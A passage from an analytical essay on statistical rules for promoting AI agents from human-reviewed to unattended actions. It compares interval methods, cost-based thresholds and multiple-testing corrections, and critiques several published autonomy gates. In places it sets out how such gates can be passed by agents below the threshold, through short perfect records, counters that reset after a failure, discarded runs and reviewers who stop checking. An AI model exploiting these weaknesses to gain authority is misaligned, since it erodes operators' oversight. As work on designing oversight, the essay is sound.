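| Straight successes | Exact 95% bound | Wilson 95% bound | Chance that an agent just below the Wilson bound passes |
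|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.649 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.787 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 6.9% |

As n grows, the chance approaches e^(−2.706), or 6.7%, so a longer record reduces the excess but never removes it.

How much this matters depends on the threshold and the length of the trial. With a threshold of 0.8, a perfect record first passes under Wilson's bound at 11 tasks, and an agent with p = 0.8 has an 8.6% chance of producing one. The exact bound requires 14 straight successes, which the same agent achieves 4.4% of the time. If the company sets 14 tasks from the start, both methods pass a perfect record and reject one with any failures. The problem arises when a company looks for the shortest perfect record that satisfies the formula, because an agent at the threshold is more likely to produce a short perfect record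 than a long one.

The lower end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval has the same weakness. It should exceed the agent's true success rate at most 2.5% of the time. But if that rate is just below the lower end calculated from 5 straight successes, the agent has a 5.8% chance of producing that record, which makes the lower end too high. The chance is 3.9% for 10 straight successes and doesn't fall below 2.5% until 46. For perfect records of seven or more successes, the lower end can safely replace a one-sided 95% bound, which is allowed to be too high 5% of the time.

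For a clean record there is an even simpler formula. Write q for the failure rate, 1 − p. The exact upper bound on q after n tasks without a failure solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 such tasks, the upper bound is about 3%, and the lower bound on the success rate is about 97%. The approximation is conservative because it overstates the upper bound, slightly for long records and more for short ones. After ten tasks without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 25.9%.

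Wilson's upper bound on the failure rate for the same record is 2.706/(n + 2.706), or about 2.7/n. After 300 clean tasks, this bound is 0.9%, while the exact bound is 1.0%. An agent that fails 0.9% of the time would complete 300 tasks without a failure in nearly 7% of attempts, so the Wilson bound provides about 93% confidence here rather than 95%. For mid-p and Jeffreys, the constant 2.7 drops to about 2.3 and 1.9, and the error rates on long clean records are about 10% and 15%.

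Brown and colleagues noticed the weakness of the Jeffreys interval at this end and proposed a modified version that replaces the lower limit for a perfect record with the Clopper–Pearson limit.

### Coverage after three runs

This affects how to interpret the claim by D'Oro and colleagues that Wilson's coverage is close to nominal with only three runs. Their evidence is a simulation based on about 19,500 set-ups of phone tasks. The agent had failed every run in about 68% of these and succeeded in every run in about 32%. They drew a plausible true success rate for each set-up using the Jeffreys prior, then simulated new runs. With three runs per set-up, Wald intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time and Wilson intervals about 95%.

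The 95% is an average over that mixture of success rates, and coverage for a single rate can be far from it. If p = 0.5, all four possible records give a two-sided 95% Wilson interval that contains p, so coverage is 100%. If p = 0.94, only a record of 3 of 3 gives an interval that contains p, because the interval for 2 of 3 ends at 0.939. Coverage is then 0.94³, or 83%.

The misses at p = 0.94 make the agent look worse than it is, so they would not lead to a false promotion. At lower success rates, the interval can make an agent look better than it is. For 3 of 3, the interval starts at 0.439, and an agent with a true success rate just below that would produce this record 8.4% of the time, not the nominal 2.5%. With the one-sided 95% bound, 0.526, the figure is 14.5%. D'Oro and colleagues use the interval to put error bars on thousands of results, and an average is a reasonable standard for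 that purpose. Their simulation does not support promoting an agent after three successful runs.

### Is the exact bound wasteful?

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". For example, if a promotion rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for the interval's lower bound, an agent must succeed on all 20 of 20 tasks to pass, because the bound for 19 successes is 0.784. An agent with p = 0.8 does so 1.2% of the time, well under the 5% that the rule allows. The rule is therefore stricter than it needs to be, and an agent with p = 0.95 passes only 36% of the time.

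The Wilson bound for 19 of 20 is 0.804, so that record passes too. The better agent's chance of promotion rises to 74%, and the borderline agent's to 6.9%. If the company tests equal numbers of each, Wilson's rule is the better choice unless a false promotion does more than about six and a half times as much harm as a missed one.

For two-sided intervals, Thulin works out the waste in general. The expected length of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is approximately

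2z√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n

The first term is the length given by the normal approximation, and 1/n is the extra length needed for the guarantee. The extra length matters mainly on short records, since it falls from 0.05 after 20 tasks to 0.001 after 1,000. To estimate a failure rate of about 5% with an interval 5 percentage points wide, a team needs 329 tasks, compared with 292 without the 1/n term.

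Several statisticians defended the guarantee in comments published with the 2001 paper. George Casella objected to calling an interval 95% when its coverage falls below that. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. They examined two other intervals with guaranteed coverage and judged the extra length negligible in most cases. Brown and colleagues replied that the extra length reached 8–10% in places, which they did not consider negligible. They added that most statistical models are only approximately true, so in practice "95%" can only mean "close to 95%".

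That reply is somewhat persuasive for agents, because their tasks are rarely independent trials with a constant success rate. But an imperfect model is a poor reason to accept an additional, easily avoided error from the formula.

Some exact two-sided intervals are shorter than Clopper and Pearson's. Agresti and Min (2001) show in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that an interval built from a single two-sided test is less conservative than one built from two one-sided tests at half the error level each. Thulin points out that with some of the shorter intervals, the 90% interval can extend beyond the 95% interval, and that others can split into separate pieces.

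None of this helps with a one-sided bound, because Clopper–Pearson already gives the highest lower bound that keeps the guarantee, as long as a better record never gets a smaller bound than a worse one. Suppose another method gave a lower bound of 0.79 for 19 successes out of 20, and at least 0.79 for 20 out of 20. An agent with p = 0.787 would score 19 or better more than 5% of the time, and each time the bound would be higher than its true p. The same argument applies to any other record.

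A company can avoid most of this waste by choosing a better number of tasks. With 22 tasks instead of 20, the exact rule at a threshold of 0.8 allows one failure. The borderline agent then passes 4.8% of the time, close to the allowed 5%, and the agent with p = 0.95 passes 70% of the time. The two extra tasks give the company nearly all of Wilson's advantage while keeping the exact rule's guarantee.

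### Which method to use

For a promotion decision, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the best default. The rule is meant to prevent false promotions, and this is the only method compared here that limits their probability to 5% whatever the agent's true success rate. The company should fix the number of tasks in advance, since checking the bound after every task requires a different kind of bound. A team whose software offers only Wilson's formula can use z = 1.96 instead of 1.645, which is cautious when the agent has completed seven or more tasks without a failure.

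The two-sided Wilson interval is a better choice for reporting how well an agent performed. Readers usually care about errors in both directions, and Clopper–Pearson would make the agent's performance look more uncertain than it is. Jeffreys does about as well unless the record is perfect or nearly perfect. Agresti–Coull is useful for teaching and hand calculation, and the rule of three is enough for a quick check of a record with no failures.

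Bayesian bounds are most useful when the company has real information to put into the prior, such as the records of forty earlier agents on the same task. The company can then estimate how likely this particular agent is to be good enough, which is what supervisors tend to ask. A uniform or Jeffreys prior contains no such information, so it can't reflect how many of the agents on trial are bad.

A bootstrap that resamples level by level is worth the extra work for the overall score on a benchmark with grouped tasks, but it has no advantage over the formulas for a few dozen outcomes on one kind of task. The Wald interval has no advantage at sample sizes this small, and a company whose promotion rule uses it should replace it before reviewing any agent with a perfect record.

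## Setting the rule for granting more authority

A lower bound prevents false promotions only if the company settles the rule before it sees the results. Someone who chooses the threshold or the length of the trial afterwards can usually find a choice that lets the agent through. The decisions come in this order:

1. Choose one type of task and one step of authority, such as letting the agent restart a service without asking when a person used to approve each restart.
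2. Set the threshold p0, the success rate above which the agent's failures would cost less than the review.
3. Set the confidence level, which caps the chance of a false promotion. At 95%, the cap is 5%.
4. Choose the interval method, by default the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.
5. Fix the number of tasks, or some other rule for when the trial ends.
6. Run the trial, compute the lower bound, and promote the agent only if the bound exceeds p0.

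### Choosing the task and counting successes

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes a similar procedure but keeps a separate record for each kind of action. Hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely rotate credentials (replace the passwords and keys that systems use). Restarting again often fixes a bad restart, but a bad rotation can lock out the people who would have to repair it. Pooling the records can hide poor performance on rotations. An agent that succeeds in 280 of 280 restarts and 15 of 20 rotations has a pooled record of 295 successes in 300 actions. The exact lower bound on its pooled success rate is 0.965, which clears a threshold of 0.95 even though the agent failed a quarter of its rotations.

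The company also has to define success for the task. A restart command that finishes without an error is not a success if the service never comes back up. An approval isn't always a success either. In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the mistake every time if it acted alone.

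*Earned Autonomy* describes an approval system that Schachter, a game developer, built for his own agents. He found that some agents reached full autonomy on work he was rewriting before he approved it, so he weighted each approval by how much of the text he had changed. An unedited draft counts as one success, a draft with up to 15% changed counts as 0.7, and one with 41–70% changed counts as nothing. The binomial methods need whole successes and failures, so the simplest equivalent is to count any output that needed a material correction as a failure. Proposals that reviewers reject or leave to time out also belong in the count, because omitting them overstates the agent's reliability.

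### Deriving the threshold from costs

The threshold should depend on how much a failure costs compared with a review. Write c for the cost of reviewing one case and H for the cost of a failure that nobody catches. If reviewers catch every failure, and putting it right costs nothing extra, review costs c per case. An agent that acts alone costs (1 − p)H per case on average. Acting alone is cheaper when

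(1 − p)H < c, or p > 1 − c/H

Suppose a review takes $5 worth of someone's time and an uncaught failure costs $100. Reviewing a case and letting the agent act alone then cost the same at p = 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, which is the threshold. An agent with p = 0.99 costs $1 per case on average when it acts alone, $4 less than a review. An agent with p = 0.90 costs $10, twice as much as a review.

The formula can also be used to find the cost ratios implied by an existing rule. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that checks each command an agent tries to run. It proposes limiting the failure rate of unattended actions to 10% for documentation and tests, 5% for ordinary shell commands, and 2% for business logic and merges. Those limits make sense if a failure costs 10, 20 and 50 times as much as a review, respectively. The paper does not derive the limits from costs and leaves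 the choice to each operator.

Reviewers miss some failures, which makes review less valuable. If they catch a share d of failures, a reviewed case costs c + (1 − d)(1 − p)H, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dH). In the example, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 if reviewers catch only half of the failures. An agent with p = 0.92 would then cost $9 per case with review and $8 without. If reviewers caught every failure, the cost with review would be only $5, so the company should try to improve review before dropping it.

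Missed failures also enter the record as successes. With d = 0.5, an agent whose true success rate is 0.90 will appear to succeed 95% of the time. The agent breaks even at a true rate of 1 − c/(dH), and at that point the success rate in the reviewers' count is 1 − c/H, so the two effects cancel exactly. A company whose record consists of reviewers' verdicts should therefore compare it with the original 0.95. The lower threshold is right only for outcomes that someone has checked more thoroughly, because using it with the reviewers' count would correct for their mistakes twice.

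A caught failure also costs money if a person has to redo the work. If redoing it costs r and reviewers catch every failure, the threshold is 1 − c/(H − r). With r = $20, the threshold falls to about 0.94.

When failures differ in size, H is their average cost. Suppose 99 of every 100 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $50,000. The average is then $599, and the threshold rises to 0.992. A short trial can't reveal this average, because an agent with p = 0.95 would cause the expensive failure only about once in 2,000 tasks. The company therefore has to estimate H from other evidence, such as incidents from when people did the same job. The average also understates the problem for a company that could not survive a single $50,000 loss.

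If staff can recognise risky tasks beforehand, those tasks should have their own threshold. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) includes a severity-based threshold in its definition of delegated authority. The system must be sufficiently confident that an action is within its instructions and the organisation's rules, and the confidence required must never fall as the action's consequences become more severe. The cost formula gives one such rule. If a review costs $5, the threshold is 0.95 for a $100 failure and 0.999 for a $5,000 one.

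For some actions, no realistic record is long enough. A failure that costs a million dollars would put the threshold at 0.999995, and the agent would need about 600,000 straight successes to show that its reliability exceeds that. Jarmak concludes that the record on such actions cannot justify wider autonomy, even if every outcome so far has been clean, and always requires human approval for them. The gate in *Scan the Skill* likewise never lets 13 classes of action run unattended, including credential access, deployments and destructive commands.

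### The rule as a hypothesis test

The promotion rule tests the hypothesis that p ≤ p0, meaning that the agent is not good enough. The company promotes the agent only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis.

If the exact lower bound is above the threshold p0, an agent whose true reliability is p0 would produce a record this good or better less than 5% of the time, and a worse agent would do so even less often. The bound is therefore above p0 exactly when the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the agent's reliability is p0 or lower. This is why the confidence level limits the probability of a false promotion.

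The test puts the burden of proof on the agent, so an agent that fails it may still be good enough. A company can adjust how much evidence it requires by changing the confidence level. For a threshold of 0.95, an agent with no failures needs at least 45 tasks to pass at 90% confidence, 59 at 95% and 90 at 99%. The 99% level suits authority that is hard to revoke, or work whose failures take weeks to discover.

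### Fifty-nine straight successes

The probability that an agent with p = 0.95 completes n tasks without a failure is 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 tasks and 0.048 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of tasks that brings the probability below 5%. The lower bound after 59 successes in 59 tasks is 0.9505. The company gives the agent 59 tasks and promotes it only if it completes all of them.

A company might instead promote an agent when its success rate is above 0.95 after 20 tasks. Because 19 of 20 is exactly 0.95, this rule also requires a perfect record, but over far fewer tasks.

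| True success rate p | Passes the 59-run plan | Average above 0.95 after 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 36% |
| 0.97 | 17% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 55% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 94% | 98% |

An agent with p = 0.90 costs twice as much without review as with it, yet it is about sixty times as likely to pass when the rule uses the average. Small changes in wording also matter. If the second company had written "at least 0.95", 19 successes would be enough, and this agent would pass 39% of the time.

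The 59-run plan rejects many agents that deserve promotion. An agent with p = 0.97 would save $2 per case by acting alone, but it passes only one time in six. Jarmak asks teams to decide before the trial what difference in performance would change their decision, and to estimate how many tasks they need to detect it. A longer trial that allows a few failures can pass more of the good agents, but it requires reviewing more tasks.

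The 4.8% figure applies to a single attempt at 59 tasks. The gate in *Scan the Skill* counts consecutive approvals and resets to zero after a rejection. *Scan the Skill* calculates that an agent with a 5% failure rate would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row, and treats this as the rule's drawback. But resetting the count also removes the 4.8% cap, because an agent that can start again after every failure will eventually complete 59 in a row, even if its true success rate is well below the threshold. Under a fixed plan, one failure ends the trial, and the agent stays under review until the company has a reason to test it again, such as having fixed the fault that caused the failure.

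### What the cap does not promise

The cap applies to each unfit agent, not to the share of promoted agents that are unfit. If a share u of the candidates is unfit and passes with probability a, and the others pass with probability b, the unfit share of those promoted is about

ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

Suppose 100 agents attempt the 59-run plan, 90 with p = 0.95 and 10 with p = 0.99. On average, 4.4 of the first group and 5.5 of the second pass, so 44% of promotions are false, meaning they go to agents with p = 0.95. If the groups were equal in size, only 8% would be false. With the original mix, about 80% of promotions under the 20-run average are false.

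The 44% is less harmful than it sounds, because an agent exactly at the threshold costs the same on average with review as without it. Agents far enough below the threshold to do real damage rarely pass. If the 90 weaker agents had p = 0.90, false promotions would make up only 3% of the total. The danger is greater for a company that set its threshold too low, because it would promote many agents close to that threshold and lose money on each.

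A company can further reduce the share of false promotions by raising the confidence level. At 99%, which requires 90 straight successes, the share in the original example falls from 44% to 18%, but only four of the ten better agents pass. Screening out weak candidates on inexpensive practice tasks before the trial also helps, because better agents then make up a larger proportion of those tested.

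The threshold also applies to each task rather than to a period of work. An agent with p = 0.99 that handles 1,000 tasks a month will fail about ten times a month, and the cost calculation already includes these failures. *Scan the Skill* gives a stricter example, in which an agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions. An operator who can tolerate only a certain number of failures per quarter should calculate the threshold from that number.

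### Testing many agents at once

Each additional agent or task type that a company tests adds another chance of a wrong promotion. *Scan the Skill* warns that an operator with 100 separate records, each tested at the 5% level, should expect roughly five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Those figures assume all 100 records come from agents exactly at the limit. If only ten of the agents are unfit, the expected number of wrong promotions is at most 0.5.

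The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 100 tests and an overall limit of 5%, each test gets 0.05%. The chance of even one false promotion is then at most 5%, whether or not the agents' failures are related. With a threshold of 0.95, each agent needs 149 straight successes instead of 59, and an agent with p = 0.99 passes 22% of the time instead of 55%.

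Holm's method gives the same guarantee and promotes at least as many agents. For each agent, the company computes a p-value, the probability that an agent at the threshold would do at least as well. It ranks the agents from the smallest p-value to the largest, then compares the first p-value with a cutoff of 0.05/m, where m is the number of agents, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It promotes agents in this order until it reaches one whose p-value is above its cutoff.

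Suppose five agents each attempt 100 tasks, and four have no failures while the fifth has one. The p-values are 0.006 for a perfect record and 0.037 for one failure. Under Bonferroni, every p-value is compared with 0.01, so only the four agents with perfect records are promoted. Under Holm's method, those four pass first, and the fifth agent's p-value is then compared with 0.05, so it is promoted too.

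A company with several agents doesn't always need a correction. If one agent answers invoices and another restarts services, each promotion has its own risks and benefits, and a separate 5% cap for each is defensible. The correction matters most when the company is choosing among candidates for the same job. If it tries twenty prompts, all with p = 0.95, and deploys whichever one passes the 59-run plan, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Bonferroni's correction would require 117 straight successes from a prompt, and the count of twenty must include any prompts the team discarded.

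Splitting the work into two stages often requires fewer tasks. The team compares all twenty prompts on one set of tasks, then tests only the best one on 59 fresh tasks. The second stage is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

Another procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of promotions that are false, which was too high in the example with 100 agents. If ten of the 100 had perfect records, the procedure would promote those ten only if their p-values were at most 0.05 × 10/100 = 0.005. After 59 straight successes the p-value is 0.048, so the procedure would promote none of them.

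### Published rules

Several recent tools compare a lower bound with a target. *gonogo*, an open-source program for judging agents on small pilots, recommends full automation only when the lower end of the interval for the pass rate clears the user's target. In an example from its documentation, an agent succeeds in 47 of 50 cases, or 94%. The interval runs from 83.8% to 97.9%, so the agent does not pass a 90% target. When the average looks good but there are too few cases, the program reports insufficient evidence and estimates how many more the user needs. The intervals match the two-sided Wilson formula, so an agent with no failures needs 73 cases to clear a 95% target.

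The program is less rigorous when selecting part of the work to automate. If an agent reports its confidence in each answer, *gonogo* tries different confidence cut-offs and picks the one that automates the most cases while keeping the lower bound above the target. It tests all the cut-offs on the same data, and the documentation mentions no correction for these multiple tests. A user should confirm the chosen cut-off on new cases.

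*ADR-0002* (2026), a design record from a software project, changes the rule for promoting an agent. The old rule required a mean score at or above a threshold over at least ten cases. The record notes that such a result could easily be ten lucky draws, and replaces the mean with a lower bound, the 2.5th percentile of a bootstrap. The project chose the bootstrap because its scores allow partial credit, and plans to switch to Wilson's interval if more than 80% of the scores on the first 50 cases are plain passes or failures. That switch may come too late, because a bootstrap cannot produce a failure from ten perfect scores. During those first 50 cases, the new rule therefore gives no more protection against a lucky perfect record than the old one.

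*Scan the Skill* uses the exact bound to derive a requirement of 59 clean runs for a 5% failure rate. The software it describes still defaults to ten clean runs for every class of action that can earn autonomy. Even an agent with p = 0.80 would meet that default in about a tenth of attempts. *Scan the Skill* acknowledges the gap and proposes using the derivation to set the default.

Other rules use an average, usually with a minimum count. AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* documents a control system for agents that manage computing clusters. By default, an agent's requests no longer need human approval once its accuracy over the last 50 graded requests is at least 0.92 and it has carried out at least 50 actions. If every grade is either right or wrong, 46 right out of 50 is enough. An agent with p = 0.90 gets at least 46 right in 43% of batches of 50, and one with p = 0.85 does so in 11%. The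 system also usefully separates the grade for whether the agent was right from the approval to act, and an administrator can require human approval for sensitive resources however good the agent's record is.

Schachter's rule requires an estimated success rate of at least 0.85 and an "uncertainty" of at most 0.15. This uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence, not on the results, so in practice the second condition sets a minimum number of outcomes rather than a confidence bound. Twelve unedited approvals in a row satisfy both conditions, and an agent with a true success rate of 0.85 has a 14% chance of getting them. A further check on the stakes of each action can still send that action to a person.

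*Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, recommends for risk assessment that people agree with the AI at least 98% of the time over a "statistically significant" volume, with no severe corrections. It does not specify how large that volume should be. In its example, staff changed 15 of 1,240 invoice decisions, which gives an exact lower bound of 0.981 and would pass. An agent with 49 agreements in 50 also meets the 98% average, but its lower bound is 0.909.

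*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) promotes an agent on a skill when the share of its outputs needing correction is below a limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person authorises the change. Taken literally, requiring a falling rate blocks an agent that has never needed a correction, since its rate cannot fall below zero. The paper recognises that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped looking, and recommends occasionally planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them.

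*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy one class of task at a time, once the agent's scores on a fixed set of test tasks meet preset targets. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level of autonomy, and leaves both for the engineers to choose. Raising both together makes sense, because a higher pass mark takes more evidence to verify. The interval methods can calculate how many scenarios a given pass mark needs, so the engineers don't have to guess.

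AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* uses a weighted score instead. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%, all measured over the last 50 actions. An agent needs 96 points to enter the tier with full access and keeps that access unless its score falls below 91. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks completed correctly, an agent with perfect marks on everything else could enter with 84% accuracy and stay with 64%. A separate minimum safety score would stop some of these agents, because operators' rejections can lower an agent's safety score. AWS sells the services that the design uses and gives no results from agents promoted this way, so the page shows what the company recommends but is not evidence of how well it works.

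The table shows what a record that only just passes would establish under four of these rules.

| Rule | Record that just passes | Success rate the rule asks for | Exact 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scan the Skill*, default setting | 10 of 10 | none stated | 0.741 |
| Schachter, automatic execution | 12 of 12 | 0.85 | 0.779 |
| AIP, no human approval | 46 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.826 |
| *gonogo*, 95% target | 73 of 73 | 0.95 | 0.960 |

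Schachter's and AIP's rules can promote an agent whose true success rate could plausibly be seven to nine percentage points below the rule's threshold. Either rule could keep its threshold but apply it to the lower bound of the confidence interval instead. An agent with no failures would then need 19 successes under Schachter's rule and 36 under AIP's.

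## What it costs to wait for more evidence

How long an agent must wait for promotion depends first on the threshold. The table gives the shortest perfect record that clears each one.

| Threshold | Wilson, one-sided 95% | Exact, one-sided 95% | Wilson with z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25 | 29 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 52 | 59 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 299 | 381 |

Each exact count is close to 3/(1 − p0), the rule of three solved for the number of tasks, so halving the permitted failure rate roughly doubles the wait. An agent that handles twenty tasks a day can finish the 59 needed for 0.95 in three working days and the 299 needed for 0.99 in three weeks. An agent that drafts one contract a week needs more than a year to finish 59.

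Wilson's one-sided interval requires fewer tasks only because its error rate is higher. Krishnamoorthy and Peng compared the exact test with the score test behind Wilson's interval in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*. In every one-sided case they tabulated, both tests needed the same number of tasks when the error rate was limited to 5%.

Allowing a few failures lets more good agents pass but requires more tasks. The exact counts follow, with the chance that an agent with a true success rate of 0.99 clears a threshold of 0.95.

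| Failures allowed | Tasks for 0.90 | Tasks for 0.95 | Tasks for 0.99 | Chance that an agent at 0.99 clears 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

The company has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans for 59 tasks and extends the trial to 93 when the agent fails once, an agent with p = 0.95 gets two chances, and its probability of promotion rises from 4.8% to 7.5%.

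### How the margin sets the wait

An agent that sometimes fails needs a record long enough to separate its true success rate p from the threshold p0. Krishnamoorthy and Peng give an approximate formula for the number of tasks:

n ≈ (z₁√(p0(1 − p0)) + z₂√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − p0)²

Here z₁ = 1.645 holds the chance of a false promotion at about 5%, and z₂ = 1.282 gives the good agent a 90% chance of promotion. For an agent at 0.99 and a threshold of 0.95, the formula gives

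n ≈ (1.645 × 0.218 + 1.282 × 0.0995)² / 0.04² = 0.236 / 0.0016 ≈ 148

The exact calculation gives 153 tasks, allowing up to three failures. The approximate formula is usually about this close. For an agent with 0.95 reliability, a threshold of 0.90 and an 80% chance of promotion, Krishnamoorthy and Peng report 183 tasks from the formula and 179 from the exact calculation.

The denominator is the square of the agent's margin over the threshold, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. The increase is somewhat larger here because the numerator also grows as p moves away from 1. An agent at 0.97 has half the margin of one at 0.99 and needs about 830 tasks.

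At the earlier costs of $5 for a review and $100 for an uncaught failure, reviewing the work of an agent that is 99% reliable while waiting for more evidence wastes $4 per task, because each $5 review prevents an expected loss of only $1.

| True success rate | Margin over 0.95 | Tasks for a 90% chance of promotion | Cost of waiting per task | Cost of the whole wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | about 150 | $4 | about $600 |
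| 0.98 | 0.03 | about 320 | $3 | about $960 |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | about 830 | $2 | about $1,660 |
| 0.96 | 0.01 | about 3,700 | $1 | about $3,700 |

Waiting for more evidence loses the company the most in total when an agent is close to the threshold. The loss per task is smallest for these agents, but the wait grows faster than that loss shrinks. The trial is pointless for many of them. If the company has only 500 tasks of this kind left, an agent with a reliability of 0.97 cannot finish an 830-task trial, and the company might as well keep reviewing the agent's work.

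### Pricing both errors

A longer trial can cost less than a short one. Suppose the company has 1,000 tasks ahead and keeps an agent under review for all of them if it fails its trial. Under the 59-task plan, an agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks costs the company $4 on each trial task. It also has a 45% chance of failing the trial, which would cost $4 on each of the other 941 tasks, so the average loss is about $1,920. The 153-task plan takes longer, but only 7% of such agents fail it, so the average loss is about $840. For this agent, the longer plan costs less whenever the company has more than about 290 tasks ahead.

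A false promotion costs a similar amount per task. An agent with 0.90 reliability loses the company $5 on each task until somebody notices, which would come to about $4,700 over 941 tasks. But this agent passes the 59-task plan only once in 500 attempts, so its expected loss from false promotion is about $9.

The 59-task plan therefore costs $1,920 on a very good agent and $9 on a poor one. The company loses more by withholding promotions than by granting them wrongly, unless poor candidates outnumber good ones by about two hundred to one. The plan caps the chance of promoting a poor agent at 5% without considering the cost of holding back a good one.

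### The case for using the average

The most serious objection to promoting an agent on a lower bound comes from a decision-theory rule that counts both costs. The average cost per task of an agent acting alone is linear in p, so the expected cost depends only on the mean of p, not on how uncertain p is. A company that wants the lowest expected cost and must make a permanent decision now should promote the agent when that mean exceeds 0.95.

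The relevant mean is that of the posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities that the company assigns to values of p after seeing the record. Starting from a uniform prior, the mean after n straight successes is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use this formula to ask how far people should trust a software development method that has worked on every project so far. With no failures, the mean reaches 0.95 after 18 tasks, where promoting and reviewing cost the same on average. With one failure it reaches 0.95 after 38 tasks, and with two after 58. The exact lower bound reaches 0.95 after 59, 93 and 124 tasks with zero, one and two failures, respectively.

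After 18 straight successes, the lower bound on p is 0.847, and under the uniform prior the probability that p is below 0.95 is 38%. The objector accepts that risk because the expected savings on agents above 0.95 balance the expected losses on those below it. On this view, a company that insists on 59 successes is waiting for more certainty than it needs.

The weak point is the condition that the company must decide now. Each further task under review costs little and may change the decision. Take a company that has 1,000 tasks ahead, holds a uniform prior, fixes the length of its trial in advance and then promotes if the posterior mean exceeds 0.95. At the same prices, the average saving per candidate is as follows:

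| Plan | Promotes if | Average saving per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 tasks, posterior mean | no failures | $0 |
| 59 tasks, exact lower bound | no failures | $53 |
| 130 tasks, exact lower bound | at most 2 failures | $69 |
| 130 tasks, posterior mean | at most 5 failures | $94 |

The savings are small because the average includes every candidate, and a uniform prior puts only 5% of them above 0.95. The best fixed length is about 130 tasks, more than twice the 59-task perfect record that the objector called excessive. So someone who cares only about expected cost should often wait longer but allow more failures. At 130 tasks, the stricter lower bound loses about a quarter of the saving.

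These figures assume that promotion is permanent. If the company checks the agent's work afterwards and can restore review cheaply, it should promote sooner.

When harm can't be undone, the total loss may not rise in proportion to the number of failures. After 18 straight successes, the posterior mean predicts 50 failures in the next 1,000 tasks, but there is a 5% chance that the agent's failure rate is above 14.6%, which would mean about 146 failures or more. A company that can absorb 50 failures but not 146 has to consider the spread as well as the mean. It could include the extra harm in the loss it assigns to each outcome and still minimise expected loss. Using the lower bound on the agent's success rate is a cruder protection, but it doesn't require an estimate of how bad ruin would be.

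The prior is also open to dispute. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean reaches 0.95 after 9 straight successes instead of 18. If nine in ten candidates have a success rate of 0.90 and the rest 0.99, reaching 0.95 takes 26. A team that wants its agent promoted can argue for whichever prior suits it. The lower bound avoids this dispute because it needs no prior.

Selection makes the choice of prior more important. Suppose a company tries twenty prompts, all with p = 0.90, and deploys any that starts with 18 straight successes. The chance that at least one prompt passes is 96%, compared with 4% under the 59-task plan. Someone who considered all twenty records would see that the group is weak and lower the estimate for a prompt that passed, but applying a uniform prior to that prompt's record alone makes no such adjustment. Neither method is safe if the team discarded failed runs before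 counting.

The expected-loss rule is better when mistakes are cheap to reverse and the prior comes from the records of similar agents. Otherwise, the lower bound's extra caution is usually worth its cost. Even with the lower bound, the company should choose the length of the trial and the confidence level based on the costs of review and failure, since costs of $5 and $100 give no reason to choose 95%.

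### Why bandit algorithms do the opposite

Some well-known algorithms favour the options with the least evidence. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, the options have unknown payoffs, and the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Many bandit algorithms pick the option with the highest upper confidence bound. This choice either yields a good payoff or soon produces evidence that the option is bad.

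*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to finding the best program for each of many games with a limited number of trial runs. For each program except the current leader, its algorithm takes the upper end of the program's interval minus the leader's average. For the leader, it takes the average minus the lower end of its interval. It then runs the program with the largest difference, because that result could do the most to change the choice. In tests on two large collections of games, the algorithm found better programs than earlier methods did with the same number of runs.

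Suppose one agent has succeeded on 5 of 5 tasks and another on 95 of 100. The first agent has the higher average, and the difference between that average and the lower end of its two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 1 − 0.566 = 0.434. The second agent's interval has an upper end of 0.978, so its difference from the leader's average is 0.978 − 1 = −0.022. The algorithm tests the first agent next because its difference is larger. A promotion rule based on the lower bound would rank the second agent higher.

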